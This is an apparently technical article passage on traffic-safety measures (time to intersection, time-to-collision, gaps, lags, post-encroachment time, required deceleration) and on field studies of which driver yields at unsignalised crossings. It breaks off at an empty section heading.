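# Predicting who yields at uncontrolled intersections from time-to-collision and time gaps

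## Crossings without signals and the times measured there

Where two roads cross without traffic lights, road users who arrive at about the same time have to settle between themselves who goes first. One yields by slowing down or stopping, and the other proceeds. Engineers and psychologists try to predict who will yield, mostly from how soon each will reach the crossing, who will get there first and by how much, and how hard each would have to brake to stop short of it. Human drivers make a similar judgement without using numbers, but an automated vehicle (AV), a vehicle whose driving system itself decides whether to yield or proceed, needs an explicit version of that judgement.

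Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2022), in *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving*, trace the measures to traffic safety research that predates automated vehicles. General Motors popularised the study of near-crashes in 1968 so that engineers would not have to rely on crash records alone, and during the 1970s several researchers worked out how to identify near-crashes objectively. Many of them chose time as the unit. Laureshyn (2010), in *Application of automated video analysis to road user behaviour*, explains that a short distance between two road users means little unless their speeds are known, while time accounts for both distance and speed.

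Most of these quantities began as measures of danger, and predicting who will yield is a second use for them. Some suit prediction well, but others can be calculated only after the encounter is over, which is too late to predict who yields.

### Rules of priority

An unsignalised crossing is any crossing without traffic lights, whether or not signs give one road priority. If there are no signs either, it is an uncontrolled intersection and a general rule applies. In most countries that drive on the right, the rule is priority to the right: a driver gives way to a vehicle coming from the right-hand side. (With a car on each of four approaches the rule gives no answer, since every driver has somebody on the right.)

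An all-way stop, common in North America, has a stop sign on every approach. Every driver must stop, no road has priority, and whoever arrives first normally leaves first. At a crossing with a priority road, signs give that road precedence, and drivers on the minor road must yield or stop even if they arrive first.

These differences matter when predicting behaviour from arrival times. Suppose one driver will reach the crossing a second before the other. At an all-way stop, the earlier driver normally has the right to go first. If that driver is on the minor road of a priority crossing, they may go first only if doing so does not hold up traffic on the main road. At an uncontrolled intersection, who has the right to go first depends on which side the other vehicle is coming from. A relation between timing and yielding measured at one type of crossing therefore may not hold at another. Some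 studies also call all-way stops uncontrolled, so the term alone does not reliably identify the type of crossing.

### The conflict zone

In *Game Theoretic Application to Intersection Management*, Qin, Ji and colleagues (2023) count 32 points where the paths of motor vehicles conflict at an ordinary four-leg crossing, with traffic turning left, turning right and going straight from every approach. Paths merge at eight of these points, split at eight and cross at sixteen. Left turns account for twelve of the sixteen crossing points, and the other four are the simplest case, where two vehicles go straight ahead from adjacent approaches.

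The conflict zone is the patch of road that both paths cover. Many models shrink it to a conflict point, which simplifies the arithmetic but ignores the time a vehicle needs to cross the zone. When the paths meet at a right angle, the zone is a rectangle, and its length along one car's path equals the width of the strip that the other car uses. Researchers can draw that strip as wide as the car or as wide as the lane. Laureshyn points out that two vehicles on oblique paths can both be in the zone at once and still miss each other.

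### Intent

Intent is a road user's decision to yield or to proceed. Nobody observes it directly, and it may change during the approach. According to Laureshyn, researchers who study traffic behaviour record speed, position, distance and visible signals, and deliberately leave out inner states such as attitude and motivation. To study intent, they have to infer it from such records.

A crude way to label who yielded is to see who enters the conflict zone first and count the other road user as yielding. This gives the outcome, but not when either of them decided. Johnsson and Laureshyn (2022), in *Identification of evasive action in traffic interactions and conflicts*, tried to estimate that moment more closely. They collected trajectories of road users who made a given manoeuvre with nobody in the way, about fifty per type of road user at each site. At every instant of a trajectory from a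 real encounter, they computed its average distance from each unhindered trajectory over the preceding 1.67 seconds. An unhindered trajectory counted as similar if that average was under 0.75 m. The algorithm marked the start of an evasive action once no similar trajectory remained, on the reasoning that nobody with a free road would travel that way.

Johnsson and Laureshyn chose the two settings to match the judgement of four experienced observers on 19 encounters, and the agreement was excellent. In one example, the cyclist departed from normal motion two time steps before the driver did, a little over a tenth of a second at their video rate. The sites were signalised intersections where right-turning motor vehicles met cyclists going straight, so the settings may not apply to two cars at a crossing without signals. The method also fails when a road user is already reacting to somebody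 else, which must be common at a busy crossing.

Another limit of any such method is that it detects the first visible departure from free driving, which comes after the decision. A driver who has decided to proceed may never depart from free driving, and the same is true of a driver who has not noticed the other car. These two drivers look the same in the trajectory data, although a third party trying to predict their next move would want to tell them apart.

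### Two cars approaching

In this example, two cars travel on straight paths that cross at a right angle. Car A is 30 m from the conflict zone and travels at 10 m/s. Car B is 32 m away and travels at 8 m/s. Distances run from the front bumper to the near edge of the zone.

The time to intersection (TTI) is the distance to the conflict zone divided by current speed:

TTI = d / v

For A this gives 30 / 10 = 3.0 s, and for B 32 / 8 = 4.0 s. One similar measure is the "time to zebra", which Várhelyi used in 1998 for cars nearing a pedestrian crossing. In *Criticality Metrics*, a catalogue of such measures, Westhofen (2026) rates time to zebra poorly as a gauge of danger because it ignores everyone except the approaching car. TTI alone has the same defect, and it also leaves out how hard the driver would have to brake, which the required deceleration measures.

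Comparing the two cars brings the other road user back in. The arrival offset is the difference between their times to intersection:

offset = TTI(B) − TTI(A) = 4.0 − 3.0 = 1.0 s

in A's favour. Most of that second comes from speed. If B were also travelling at 10 m/s, the extra 2 m would be worth only 0.2 s.

An offset of one second does not mean that A will be out of the way a second before B arrives, because A has to cross the zone and takes its own length along. Let the zone be 3 m long and the car 4.5 m. A's rear bumper leaves the zone after

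(30 + 3 + 4.5) / 10 = 3.75 s

and B's front bumper arrives at 4.0 s. If both hold their speed, the zone will stand empty for 0.25 s. This is the predicted post-encroachment time, or predicted PET. It depends on how the analyst has drawn the zone: with a strip only as wide as a 1.8 m car, A would clear after 3.63 s and the margin would be 0.37 s.

Laureshyn calls this predicted margin the time advantage, a name Hansson used in 1975 in work on traffic flow. The framework that Laureshyn, Svensson and Hydén published in the same year as the thesis, in *Evaluation of traffic safety, based on micro-level behavioural data* (2010), has the same aim of providing a set of indicators that can follow an encounter continuously. Since entry and exit are awkward to define on oblique paths, Laureshyn restates time advantage as the smallest delay to the first road user that would produce a collision if both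 otherwise kept their speed and path. If A is delayed by 0.25 s, its rear bumper is just leaving as B's front bumper arrives, so the time advantage is again 0.25 s.

The name "time advantage" is also used for the arrival offset. The formula in Westhofen's catalogue suggests how this can happen. It treats each road user as a point and takes the difference between the times at which the two points pass the place where their paths cross. A point has no length, so it arrives at the crossing and clears it at the same moment, which makes predicted PET and arrival offset equal. For A and B, with the crossing place 30 m and 32 m away, the formula gives 1.0 s. A reader who sees a "time advantage of one second" therefore has to check whether the calculation gave the vehicles a length.

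Time advantage gives some indication of who will yield. Laureshyn treats small values as a matter of safety, and values above two or three seconds as a measure of one road user's power over the other when they compete for the same space. A road user with a large advantage will most likely pass first. When the advantage is small, the second to arrive may speed up and try to pass first, mainly if that road user is the "stronger" one, such as a car against a pedestrian or a truck against a car. Laureshyn adds that the time until the second road user arrives also matters. For A and B it is 4.0 s, so both drivers can still change a margin of a quarter of a second quite easily.

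### Time-to-collision

The most widely used of these measures is time-to-collision (TTC), the time until two road users would collide if both kept their speed and path. Hayward (1972) proposed it in *Near-miss determination through use of a scale of danger* as the unit of an objective scale for detecting near misses. According to Laureshyn, its original name was "time measured to collision". That name was a little misleading, because analysts cannot measure TTC and must calculate it by predicting where both road users will go.

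TTC exists only on a collision course. For two vehicles meeting at a right angle, van der Horst in 1990 put the condition into a formula, which Laureshyn reproduces. Call the first vehicle to arrive 1 and the second 2. There is a collision course if vehicle 2 arrives after vehicle 1 has entered the zone and before it has left:

d₁ / v₁ < d₂ / v₂ < (d₁ + l₁ + w₂) / v₁

where l₁ is the length of vehicle 1 and w₂ the width of vehicle 2. If the condition holds, TTC = d₂ / v₂, the arrival time of the second vehicle. The speed of the first vehicle helps to decide whether there is a TTC but has no influence on its value.

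With the 3 m zone in place of w₂, the condition for A and B becomes 3.0 < 4.0 < 3.75, which is false. No collision is predicted, so strict TTC is undefined (some authors write infinity). But if B were travelling just above 8.53 m/s, less than 2 km/h faster than it is, it would arrive before A had cleared, and TTC would change from undefined to about 3.75 s.

Westhofen and colleagues regard this as a general weakness of TTC at intersections. Even when two paths cross, a collision is predicted only if both vehicles will be in the same place at the same time. A model that treats vehicles as moving points hardly ever predicts this, so TTC is infinite in many scenes. Giving the vehicles a realistic size helps, and so does predicting several possible trajectories for each. In work from 1998 that Laureshyn cites, Svensson modelled road users as slightly larger than they are so that near misses would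 also get a value. One reason was that road users who are just off a collision course still seem to behave as if they were on one.

The gaps in the data can bias research on yielding. A driver who slows early to yield may never be on a collision course, which leaves TTC undefined. A data set that keeps only encounters with a defined TTC will therefore tend to lose these early yielders and keep the cases where nobody gave way in time.

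Even when TTC is defined, a single value does not determine the outcome. Laureshyn takes an example from Hydén, who originated the Swedish method for observing traffic conflicts. A pedestrian is crossing in front of a car that is 16.5 m away and travelling at 15 m/s, giving a TTC of 1.1 s. If neither reacts, they collide. But the pedestrian may hurry a little and get clear, the driver may brake briefly and let the pedestrian pass, or the pedestrian may freeze and the driver brake to a halt. Even the lowest TTC reached is much the same in these three cases, around 0.2 s.

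Researchers who want a number for every encounter often divide the second vehicle's distance to the intersection by its speed and report the result as TTC, without testing for a collision course. For A and B this gives 4.0 s, which is really B's time to intersection. Laureshyn calls the same quantity T₂ and shows that it equals the last value of TTC at the moment when two road users leave a collision course, which is also when time advantage begins to grow from zero. T₂ and time advantage together can therefore describe an encounter continuously.

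Laureshyn applies the timing measures to a car and a pedestrian at a pedestrian crossing. At first the pedestrian hesitates and the car has the time advantage. Then the pedestrian, who has priority, decides to go and walks faster. The car's advantage falls to zero, the two are on a collision course, and TTC decreases. The driver brakes, which ends the collision course and gives the pedestrian a growing time advantage. A forecast made in the first second would have predicted that the car would pass first. The pedestrian's intent changed after that, and the timing measures reflected the change only as the pedestrian's speed changed.

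### Gaps and lags

On a priority road the minor-road driver usually faces a stream of vehicles instead of a single one. The time gap is the interval between two successive vehicles in that stream, from the moment the rear of one passes a given line until the front of the next arrives there:

gap = t(front of next vehicle) − t(rear of previous vehicle)

The lag is what remains for a driver who turns up partway through, counted from that driver's own arrival at the crossing:

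lag = t(front of next vehicle) − t(arrival of waiting driver)

Car C follows A at 10 m/s, starting 84.5 m from the zone. A's rear bumper passes the near edge of the zone after 3.45 s and C's front bumper reaches it after 8.45 s, leaving a gap of 5.0 s. B arrives at 4.0 s, so its lag is 4.45 s. If B had been waiting at the edge from the start, its lag in front of A would have been 3.0 s, the same as A's time to intersection. Some studies measure gaps from front bumper to front bumper, which would make this gap 5.45 s.

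Whether a driver accepts a gap depends on the driver as well as the traffic. Westhofen's catalogue cites the interACT project, which found many influences on acceptance besides the size of the gap, including the driver's age and gender, the time already spent waiting, distraction and the condition of the street. Researchers have to estimate the critical gap, which a driver is as likely to accept as to reject, from many accepted and rejected gaps.

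### What exists only afterwards

Post-encroachment time (PET) is the measured time between the first road user leaving the conflict zone and the second entering it:

PET = t(entry of second) − t(exit of first)

Post-encroachment time (PET) comes from Allen, Shin and Cooper's *Analysis of Traffic Conflicts and Collisions* (1978). They reviewed videotapes of collisions and conflicts and found that braking, the usual sign of a conflict, was inadequate. They evaluated seven other definitions and concluded that at least two explained accidents better. According to Westhofen's catalogue, PET had the highest correlation with the collision history of the sites in the study, but the correlation was not statistically significant.

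An observer with a stopwatch and a view of the zone can record PET without predicting anything, but each encounter gives at most one value. The catalogue lists two cases in which PET is undefined or may become undefined, namely when both road users enter the zone before either has left it and when one of them stops inside.

Suppose B's driver sees A, slows down and reaches the zone after 5.5 s instead of 4.0 s, while A carries on as before. The measured PET is 5.5 − 3.75 = 1.75 s. The predicted PET at the start was 0.25 s, and B's yielding added the other 1.5 s. A model meant to predict yielding should therefore not use measured PET as an input, because it already reflects whether B yielded. A model that used it would appear accurate on recorded data but could not run in a moving car, where the second entry has not happened yet. Allen and colleagues also had intermediate versions, which,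 according to the catalogue, use the first road user's observed exit and predict the second's entry by assuming constant speed. These are available a little earlier, but still only after the first road user has gone through.

The lowest TTC of an encounter, which Hayward used in his analysis, can likewise be known only afterwards. Johnsson and Laureshyn prefer the TTC at the moment when someone begins to evade, which Hydén named time-to-accident. They argue that until that moment, the behaviour of unhindered road users predicts fairly well where the two are heading. After it, at least one of them is no longer behaving that way, so a TTC that assumes they both are is unreliable. Johnsson and Laureshyn attribute the minimum's popularity to convenience, since a computer can pick the lowest number in a sequence far more easily than it can recognise the start of an evasive action.

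| Measure | Cars A and B | When a value exists |
|---|---|---|
| Time to intersection (TTI) | A 3.0 s, B 4.0 s | During the approach |
| Arrival offset | 1.0 s in A's favour | During the approach |
| Predicted PET (Laureshyn's time advantage) | 0.25 s | During the approach, off a collision course |
| Strict TTC | Undefined | During the approach, on a collision course |
| Second car's TTI, reported as TTC | 4.0 s | During the approach |
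| Gap between A and C | 5.0 s | As a prediction during the approach; measured once C arrives |
| Lag for B before C | 4.45 s | As a prediction during the approach; measured once C arrives |
| Measured PET | 1.75 s if B slows and arrives at 5.5 s | Afterwards |
| Lowest strict TTC | None if both hold their speed | Afterwards |

Apart from the current distances and speeds, every measure in the table that is available during the approach depends on a prediction, usually that both cars will keep their present speed. That assumption fails when a driver is about to slow down to yield.

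### Reading published values of TTC

The same encounter between A and B has no TTC in one study and a TTC of 4.0 s in another, and both results are correct under the definitions used. An average over many encounters doesn't show whether it includes only pairs on a collision course, as the strict definition requires, or everybody who came near the crossing, as the looser one allows.

The moment of measurement matters just as much. B's time to intersection is 1.0 s when A enters the zone and 0.25 s when A leaves. It reaches zero when B drives in, as it does for every car that goes through a crossing, whether or not there is any danger. Laureshyn reports that Hydén and van der Horst both used a TTC of 1.5 s as the limit for a serious conflict. They meant this limit for road users on a collision course, and it does not identify a serious conflict when applied to the arrival time of a second car.

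The choice of measuring points also changes the values. B's time is 4.0 s when the distance is measured from the car's bumper to the edge of the zone, but about 4.5 s when it is measured from the middle of the car to the middle of the zone. This difference is twice the predicted margin between the two cars. Two published TTC values are comparable only if the studies used the same rule on whether a collision course is required, took the value at the same moment, and measured the distance between the same points.

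## How speed changes the urgency of an approach

Two drivers who will reach a crossing at the same moment may not be equally able to stop before it. Suppose both have a time to intersection (TTI) of 3.0 s, but one is travelling at 10 m/s and the other at 20 m/s. The faster car is twice as far away (60 m instead of 30 m) but needs four times the distance to stop at the same braking rate, a difference that TTI does not capture.

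### Required deceleration

The required deceleration is the constant braking that would bring a car to rest exactly at the edge of the conflict zone. A car that brakes from speed v at a constant rate a stops after v² / (2a). Setting this equal to the distance d and solving for a gives

required deceleration = v² / (2d)

Since d = v × TTI, one v cancels:

required deceleration = v / (2 × TTI)

With 3 s left, the car at 10 m/s must brake at 10 / 6 = 1.7 m/s² to stop in time, and the car at 20 m/s must brake at 3.3 m/s². The divisor is 6 s, twice the TTI, because a car that brakes steadily to a halt averages half its initial speed and so takes twice as long to cover the distance. Both drivers have 6 s in which to stop, but the faster one has to lose twice as much speed in that time.

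In the earlier example, the required deceleration is 1.7 m/s² for car A (10 m/s, 3.0 s away) and 1.0 m/s² for car B (8 m/s, 4.0 s away). A will arrive first and would have to brake harder, so both measures suggest that A will go first. But the two measures can disagree. If A were 15 m away at 5 m/s, it would still arrive a second before B but would need to brake at only 0.8 m/s², less than B.

Urgency also grows increasingly fast as a driver holds speed. A's required deceleration rises to 2.5 m/s² with two seconds left, 5 m/s² with one second left and 10 m/s² with half a second left. The last figure is about the most a car can manage on dry asphalt.

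Yielding often takes less than a full stop. If B's driver brakes at once and reaches the zone after 5.5 s instead of 4.0 s, a steady 0.8 m/s² is enough. A's driver has a harder task. To let B clear the zone first, A would have to brake at 1.6 m/s² and would arrive at about 2 m/s, which is nearly a stop. Required deceleration is therefore an upper limit on what yielding costs, and how far the true cost lies below it depends on the other car. (Researchers have also measured required deceleration in traffic around automated vehicles.)

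### The commitment point

Drivers do not brake the instant they need to. During a reaction time ρ the car covers vρ at its old speed, and then it needs at least v² / (2β) to stop, where β is the hardest braking the driver can or will use. The driver can still stop before the conflict zone only if

d > vρ + v² / (2β)

Dividing by v turns this into a condition on time:

TTI > ρ + v / (2β)

The commitment point is the place on the approach where the two sides of the inequality are equal. Beyond it, the driver can no longer stop short of the zone within the braking limit β. The same inequality can serve as a legal threshold for letting an automated vehicle enter a crossing.

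An older, related condition comes from work on collision warnings. *The impact of collision avoidance systems on driver behavior and traffic safety* (Janssen, 1989) gave a "worst case" rule for car following, which assumes that the car in front may brake fully at any moment. The rule adds the distance the follower covers during the reaction time to the difference between the two cars' braking distances. If the front car is stationary, that difference equals the follower's whole braking distance, and the rule is the commitment condition for a stationary obstacle. Janssen illustrated the rule with a reaction time of 1.0 s and braking of 7 m/s².

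The table uses those two values for hard braking, and 3 m/s² as a round figure for comfortable braking.

| Car | TTI now | Required deceleration | TTI needed to stop comfortably | TTI needed to stop with hard braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 10 m/s | 3.0 s | 1.7 m/s² | 2.7 s | 1.7 s |
| B, 8 m/s | 4.0 s | 1.0 m/s² | 2.3 s | 1.6 s |
| Third car, 20 m/s | 3.0 s | 3.3 m/s² | 4.3 s | 2.4 s |

The car at 20 m/s has already passed its comfortable commitment point, although its driver could still stop by braking hard. A and B can both still stop comfortably. If both hold their speed, A passes its comfortable point after 0.3 s and B after 1.7 s, so for about 1.4 s only B's driver can stop without braking hard. A passes its hard-braking point after 1.3 s and B after 2.4 s, so for about 1.1 s only B can stop at all. On these figures, B is more likely to yield, and the case for that grows stronger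 during the approach even though the arrival offset stays at one second.

The result is sensitive to the reaction time ρ. TRL, the British transport research laboratory, quotes a summary of the evidence that gives a minimum reaction time of about 0.75 s in a fairly simple situation, with 85 to 95 per cent of drivers responding within about 1.5 s. If ρ were 1.5 s, A would need 3.2 s to stop comfortably and would already be too close. A driver whose foot is resting on the brake has almost no reaction delay, and could stop A by braking hard from as little as 0.7 s away.

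ρ is not a fixed property of a driver either. *A farewell to brake reaction times* (2016), which deals with rear-end crashes, argues that drivers respond fairly quickly to visual looming, the growth of the other vehicle's image as it gets closer, rather than slowly to a single moment at which the hazard appears. It also argues that looming builds up late and that drivers increase their braking faster when the situation is more urgent. A single pair of values for ρ and β is therefore a convenient approximation, and a forecast near the commitment point should allow for a range of both.

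### The Swedish traffic conflict technique

Observers of near misses also had to account for speed, because a time that leaves a slow cyclist plenty of room may leave a fast driver almost none. The Swedish traffic conflict technique, which researchers at Lund University developed in the 1970s, grades a conflict by time and speed together. Hydén (1987) gave the technique its classical form in *The development of a method for traffic safety evaluation*.

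Laureshyn and Várhelyi (2018), in *The Swedish Traffic Conflict Technique*, set out the procedure for observers. The two road users must be on a collision course. The observer notes who takes evasive action first and estimates that person's speed and distance to the expected collision point at that moment. Distance divided by speed gives Hydén's time-to-accident. The observer then reads the severity level from a diagram of this time against speed, and anything above level 26 counts as serious. If both road users react at the same moment, the observer grades both and keeps the lower level.

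The lines between the levels follow a motor vehicle's ability to stop on dry asphalt. When evasive action starts, the reaction time is already over, so only the v / (2β) part of the commitment condition remains, and a faster vehicle needs more time for the same level. In the manual's sample results, one conflict between a cyclist and a car had 0.8 s left at 11 km/h and received level 25. Another had more time, 1.1 s, but at 32 km/h, and received level 26. The required deceleration was 1.9 m/s² in the first conflict and 4.0 m/s² in the second, so the conflict with the higher level required harder braking.

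Stopping ability is a sensible measure for drivers because, as Hydén found, over 90 per cent of their evasive manoeuvres are braking. It suits cyclists and pedestrians less well, because cyclists more often swerve and pedestrians can stop or jump back almost at once. Their low speed also lowers the grade whenever they react first. Laureshyn and Várhelyi mention Shbeeb's 2000 proposal to use the motor vehicle's speed in every conflict with a pedestrian, whoever reacts first.

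Svensson and Hydén (2005) wanted to place normal encounters on the same scale of time and speed so that researchers could also learn from interactions that went well. But much ordinary yielding happens before there is a collision course to grade. Johnsson and Laureshyn applied their evasive-action algorithm to 417 everyday encounters between motor vehicles and cyclists at their Spanish site. In 69 per cent of them, somebody adjusted their movement when none of the predicted pairs of paths led to a collision. Only 15 per cent involved an adjustment that began while a collision was still possible on those predictions. The technique's strict definition would exclude most of the first group.

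### When drivers start to brake

The commitment condition gives the last moment at which a driver can brake. Van der Horst, a Dutch researcher on road user behaviour, tested when drivers think that moment has come in a field experiment described in *Time-to-collision and collision avoidance systems* (Van der Horst and Hogema, 1994). Participants drove at a set speed towards a polystyrene model of the back of a passenger car. The instructions were to begin braking normally at the last moment they thought they could stop safely, or to begin braking hard at the last moment they could still stop just in front of the object. The results cover approach speeds of 30, 50 and 70 km/h. Because the object did not move, TTC here is the same calculation as TTI.

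With the normal instruction, drivers started to brake at a TTC of 2.5 s on average. At 50 km/h this would require a deceleration of 2.8 m/s², close to the 3 m/s² used for comfortable braking above. Van der Horst (1989) reports in *Time-to-collision as a measure for critical behaviour in traffic* that TTC at the onset of braking rose with speed, but less than it would have if drivers had always started braking at the same required deceleration. In that case, it would have been proportional to speed, and more than twice as long at 70 km/h as at 30. Drivers who approached faster therefore had to brake harder. A model that assumes braking starts at a fixed TTI will predict that fast drivers brake later than they do, and one that assumes a fixed required deceleration will predict that they brake earlier than they do.

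The lowest TTC during the stop averaged about 1.1 s, whatever the speed or the instruction, so the drivers left a margin. With constant braking to a halt exactly at the object, TTC would fall to zero. At a steady 3 m/s², a minimum of 1.1 s corresponds to stopping about 1.8 m short, so a realistic commitment point is slightly earlier than the formula gives.

In *Time-to-collision as a cue for decision-making in braking*, Van der Horst took the results as support for the hypothesis that drivers use TTC both to decide to brake and to control their braking. Drivers can get TTC from the optic flow field, the pattern of motion in the visual scene, without working out distance and speed. But people consistently underestimate TTC when asked to estimate it.

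These experiments asked for the last possible moment, and drivers who are free to choose usually brake earlier. In a simulator study with 32 participants, van der Horst and Hogema had slower cars appear ahead at various distances in fog and in clear conditions. The TTC at which drivers released the accelerator followed a straight line:

TTC at release = 0.83 × (TTC when the car ahead became visible) − 1.15 s

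Drivers who first saw the other car when it was 10 s away released the accelerator when it was about 7.2 s away, and those who first saw it at 5 s did so at 3.0 s. Drivers with more time kept a larger margin. The study concerned cars travelling in the same direction, but if the same holds at a crossing, any forecast of who yields would need to include the distance at which the drivers can first see each other.

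Evidence from a real intersection is less direct. In *Varying critical time to collision*, Jiao, Calvert and colleagues used drone recordings of 10,510 vehicles at an intersection in the United States to estimate how the average spacing between approaching vehicles grows with their relative speed. They treated the slope as a critical TTC, the time before a possible collision at which drivers feel clear discomfort, and obtained 2.84 s for vehicles moving at an angle to each other. They inferred discomfort from spacing rather than measuring it. A single slope fitted the data imperfectly, because the slope was lower below a relative speed of about 10 m/s and higher above it. One would expect this if drivers allow for braking distance, which grows with the square of speed, but Jiao and colleagues leave the cause open, and their data cover only one intersection.

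### What urgency can reveal about intent

Suppose A is now 2.0 s from the conflict zone and still travelling at 10 m/s, with a required deceleration of 2.5 m/s². Its driver may be about to brake, since van der Horst's participants braked at about this point, but may also have decided to go first or not have noticed B. These possibilities lead to opposite forecasts, and high urgency is consistent with all of them. Waiting would make the outcome clearer but leave less time to act, because half a second later A will be past its hard-braking commitment point and unable to stop even if its driver wants to yield. Janssen met the same difficulty in designing collision warnings, because a system that sounds only when needed would have to identify in advance which drivers are not going to react.

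The start of braking and its strength both help distinguish a driver who is about to yield from the others. If a car brakes harder than its current required deceleration, the required deceleration falls and the car will stop short of the zone. If it brakes more gently, the required deceleration keeps rising, and the driver may be slowing only to see better or arrive later, not to stop.

However, observers notice the start of braking late. A car that starts to brake at 3 m/s² is less than 40 cm behind its unbraked position after half a second, and a driver on the crossing road cannot see its brake lights. In Johnsson and Laureshyn's study, four experienced observers marked the start of evasive action on video that they could replay frame by frame. At the Spanish site, they still typically differed from their joint average by 0.2 to 0.3 s, in cases chosen because the action was clear. Car A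 has only 0.3 s between its starting position and its comfortable commitment point.

It also helps to observe whether the car has passed its last stopping point without braking. A driver who holds speed past the last point for a comfortable stop is more likely to proceed, because stopping to yield would now take hard braking. Past the last point for a hard stop, calculated with a short reaction time and a high braking limit, the car will enter the zone even if the driver tries to stop. Who goes first is then nearly certain, but the driver may still be inattentive.

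An observer can't tell whether a driver chose to proceed or had no choice without also knowing when the other car came into view. If A's driver could see B well before the comfortable commitment point and kept going, the driver plausibly decided to proceed, but may instead have been inattentive. The driver at 20 m/s in the table was already past that point with 3.0 s left. If B came into view only then, the lack of gentle braking is not evidence that the driver decided to go first.

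## Who gives way when two vehicles meet: observations of drivers

Whether a driver stops for another vehicle depends on whether speed and distance still allow it, on who has priority, and on whether both drivers agree about who has priority. Researchers have studied this by asking drivers what they would do, watching real crossings and staging encounters in simulators. Surveys let researchers vary one feature of a crossing at a time, but drivers may not do what they say. Roadside observers see what drivers do, though not what they noticed or intended. In a simulator, researchers can repeat the same encounter exactly, but the drivers know that nobody can get hurt.

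### Formal and informal rules

The formal rule is the one in the traffic law, such as priority to the right. Drivers also follow informal rules, which are habits common enough at a crossing for other drivers to count on them. According to Polders, De Ceunynck and colleagues (2012), in *Road safety differences between priority intersections and intersections with priority*, such habits develop where the formal rule doesn't match the design of the road. They become dangerous when one driver follows the law and the other follows the habit, since both may then expect to go first. (If the mismatch runs the other way, both wait.)

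Helmers and Aberg (1978), in *Förarbeteende i gatukorseningar i relation till företradesregler och vägutformning*, studied drivers at forty urban crossings in Sweden with different layouts and priority rules. They recorded each driver's speed and how far the driver turned their head, and asked which priority rule applied. Behaviour was largely systematic, but at certain types of crossing drivers broke the rule. They broke the priority-to-the-right rule most often when the car from the right came out of a connecting street that looked less important. Drivers on both roads then behaved as if the through road had priority, so predictions based only on the law would have been repeatedly wrong at such a crossing.

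In the doctoral thesis *Driver Interaction*, Björklund (2005) surveyed 1,276 Swedish drivers aged 18 to 74 about how often they would yield in ten hypothetical encounters. The instructions made clear that neither road was a major road, so priority to the right applied. The drivers' answers depended a good deal on the direction the other car came from, but also on the width of the roads and the other driver's behaviour. According to a summary by Polders and colleagues, drivers said they would yield more often to a car from an equally wide or wider road than to one from a narrower road, and more often when the driver with priority kept up speed than when that driver slowed down.

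The effect of slowing is hard to attribute to timing, because a driver with priority who slows down will arrive later and also seems to be giving way. Either could encourage the other driver to go.

The respondents also differed in how they said they behaved. One group said they rarely yielded, another that they always did, a third that they mostly followed the right-hand rule, and a fourth that it depended on the crossing. If these differences carry over to the road, two drivers with identical arrival times may behave differently, and an observer cannot know beforehand which kind of driver is approaching. Björklund's thesis included a small field study to examine the validity of the self-reports.

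### Arrival order at two Belgian crossings

A later analysis by Polders's team at Hasselt University compared the two kinds of priority at two intersections in the Belgian province of Limburg. At one, yield signs and road markings gave one road priority. The other was uncontrolled, with priority to the right. They were otherwise similar, with four legs, roads of equal width, a 50 km/h limit, residential surroundings and no cycle paths. At both, one road carried about nine times as much traffic as the other.

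One observer spent thirty hours at each crossing in November and December 2011, always in dry daylight to see into the cars. Two cars counted as interacting if they were near the crossing at the same time, within 50 m on the busier road and 25 m on the quieter one. The team checked most entries against video, and a second observer coded 113 interactions independently, with good agreement. A violation means the driver without priority went first.

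| | Signed priority road | Priority to the right |
|---|---|---|
| Interactions | 182 | 201 |
| Violations | 15 (8%) | 54 (27%) |
| Driver without priority reached the crossing first | 112 | 71 |
| Driver with priority reached it first | 15 | 77 |
| Both reached it together | 55 | 53 |

The team then fitted logistic regression models, which estimate how each variable changes the odds of a violation (violations divided by encounters without one). At the signed crossing, the odds were 4.6 times as high when the driver on the minor road arrived first. At the uncontrolled intersection, the coefficient for arriving first was 1.198, which the team's method converts to odds about 3.3 times as high. The team concluded that yielding is partly first come, first served. It also suggested that the pattern could arise because drivers without priority who arrive first have more opportunity to misjudge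 the other car's speed or arrival time.

Odds ratios can make arrival order look like a stronger predictor than it was. At the signed crossing, 112 minor-road drivers arrived first, but at least 97 of them waited, since there were only 15 violations in all. Excluding ties, predicting that the first to arrive goes first would have been right in at most 30 of 127 encounters. The formal rule alone was right in 167 of 182. On a signed priority road, arrival order helps identify exceptions to the rule but is a much less accurate predictor than the rule itself.

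The formal rule was right less often at the uncontrolled intersection, in 147 of 201 encounters. The team's counts imply that drivers on the busier road got priority in 78 of the 86 encounters where the rule gave it to them, while drivers on the quieter road got it in only 69 of 115. More than half of the drivers on the busier road looked neither left nor right, and about as many held their speed. Nearly everyone on the quieter road looked both ways, and most slowed or stopped. The busier road was an informal main road, much like the through roads that Helmers and Aberg had described.

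This imbalance also explains why violations at the uncontrolled intersection were less likely when the driver from the quieter road arrived first, which seems to contradict first come, first served. In 46 of the 54 violations, a driver on the busier road went ahead of a driver from the quieter road who had priority. If arriving first strengthens a driver's claim, these violations should be rarer when the driver from the quieter road arrives first.

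Whether drivers stopped, slowed or kept their speed predicted violations better than arrival order did. At the uncontrolled intersection, compared with when the driver without priority slowed, the odds of a violation were about one sixth as high when that driver stopped and 4.7 times as high when that driver kept the same speed. When the driver with priority stopped, the odds were 8.6 times as high as when that driver slowed. These figures also use the team's conversion, and they are less useful for forecasting than they look, because a driver who has stopped has practically yielded already. At the signed crossing, stopping also went with fewer violations, but 179 of the 182 minor-road drivers stopped, so the comparison depends on the three who did not.

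Arrival order calls for similar caution. The observer noted who reached the edge of the crossing first, after any braking on the approach, so a driver who slowed to yield will often have been recorded as the later arrival. Based on the arrival offset calculated from the speeds a few seconds earlier, the same driver might have been expected to arrive first.

Explicit communication (horns, hand gestures and flashed headlights) had no significant effect on violations at either crossing, but this is weak evidence because drivers used it only ten times in 383 interactions. The drivers' age and gender had no significant effect either. On the signed priority road, violations were more likely when the main-road driver looked to the right, but at the uncontrolled intersection they were more likely when the driver on the busier road did not look to either side. Polders and colleagues cite a Finnish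 study in which drivers who looked to the right drove more slowly, so looking may just accompany a lower speed. The Hasselt team had no speed measurements for the individual encounters and couldn't separate the effect of looking from that of speed.

The comparison covers only one crossing of each kind, so the gap between 8 and 27 per cent could partly reflect local differences between the crossings. The figure for priority to the right is not unusual, though. Johannessen had earlier found that 75 per cent of drivers complied with that rule at four-leg crossings and 56 per cent at three-leg ones.

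### Turning in front of a car that has priority

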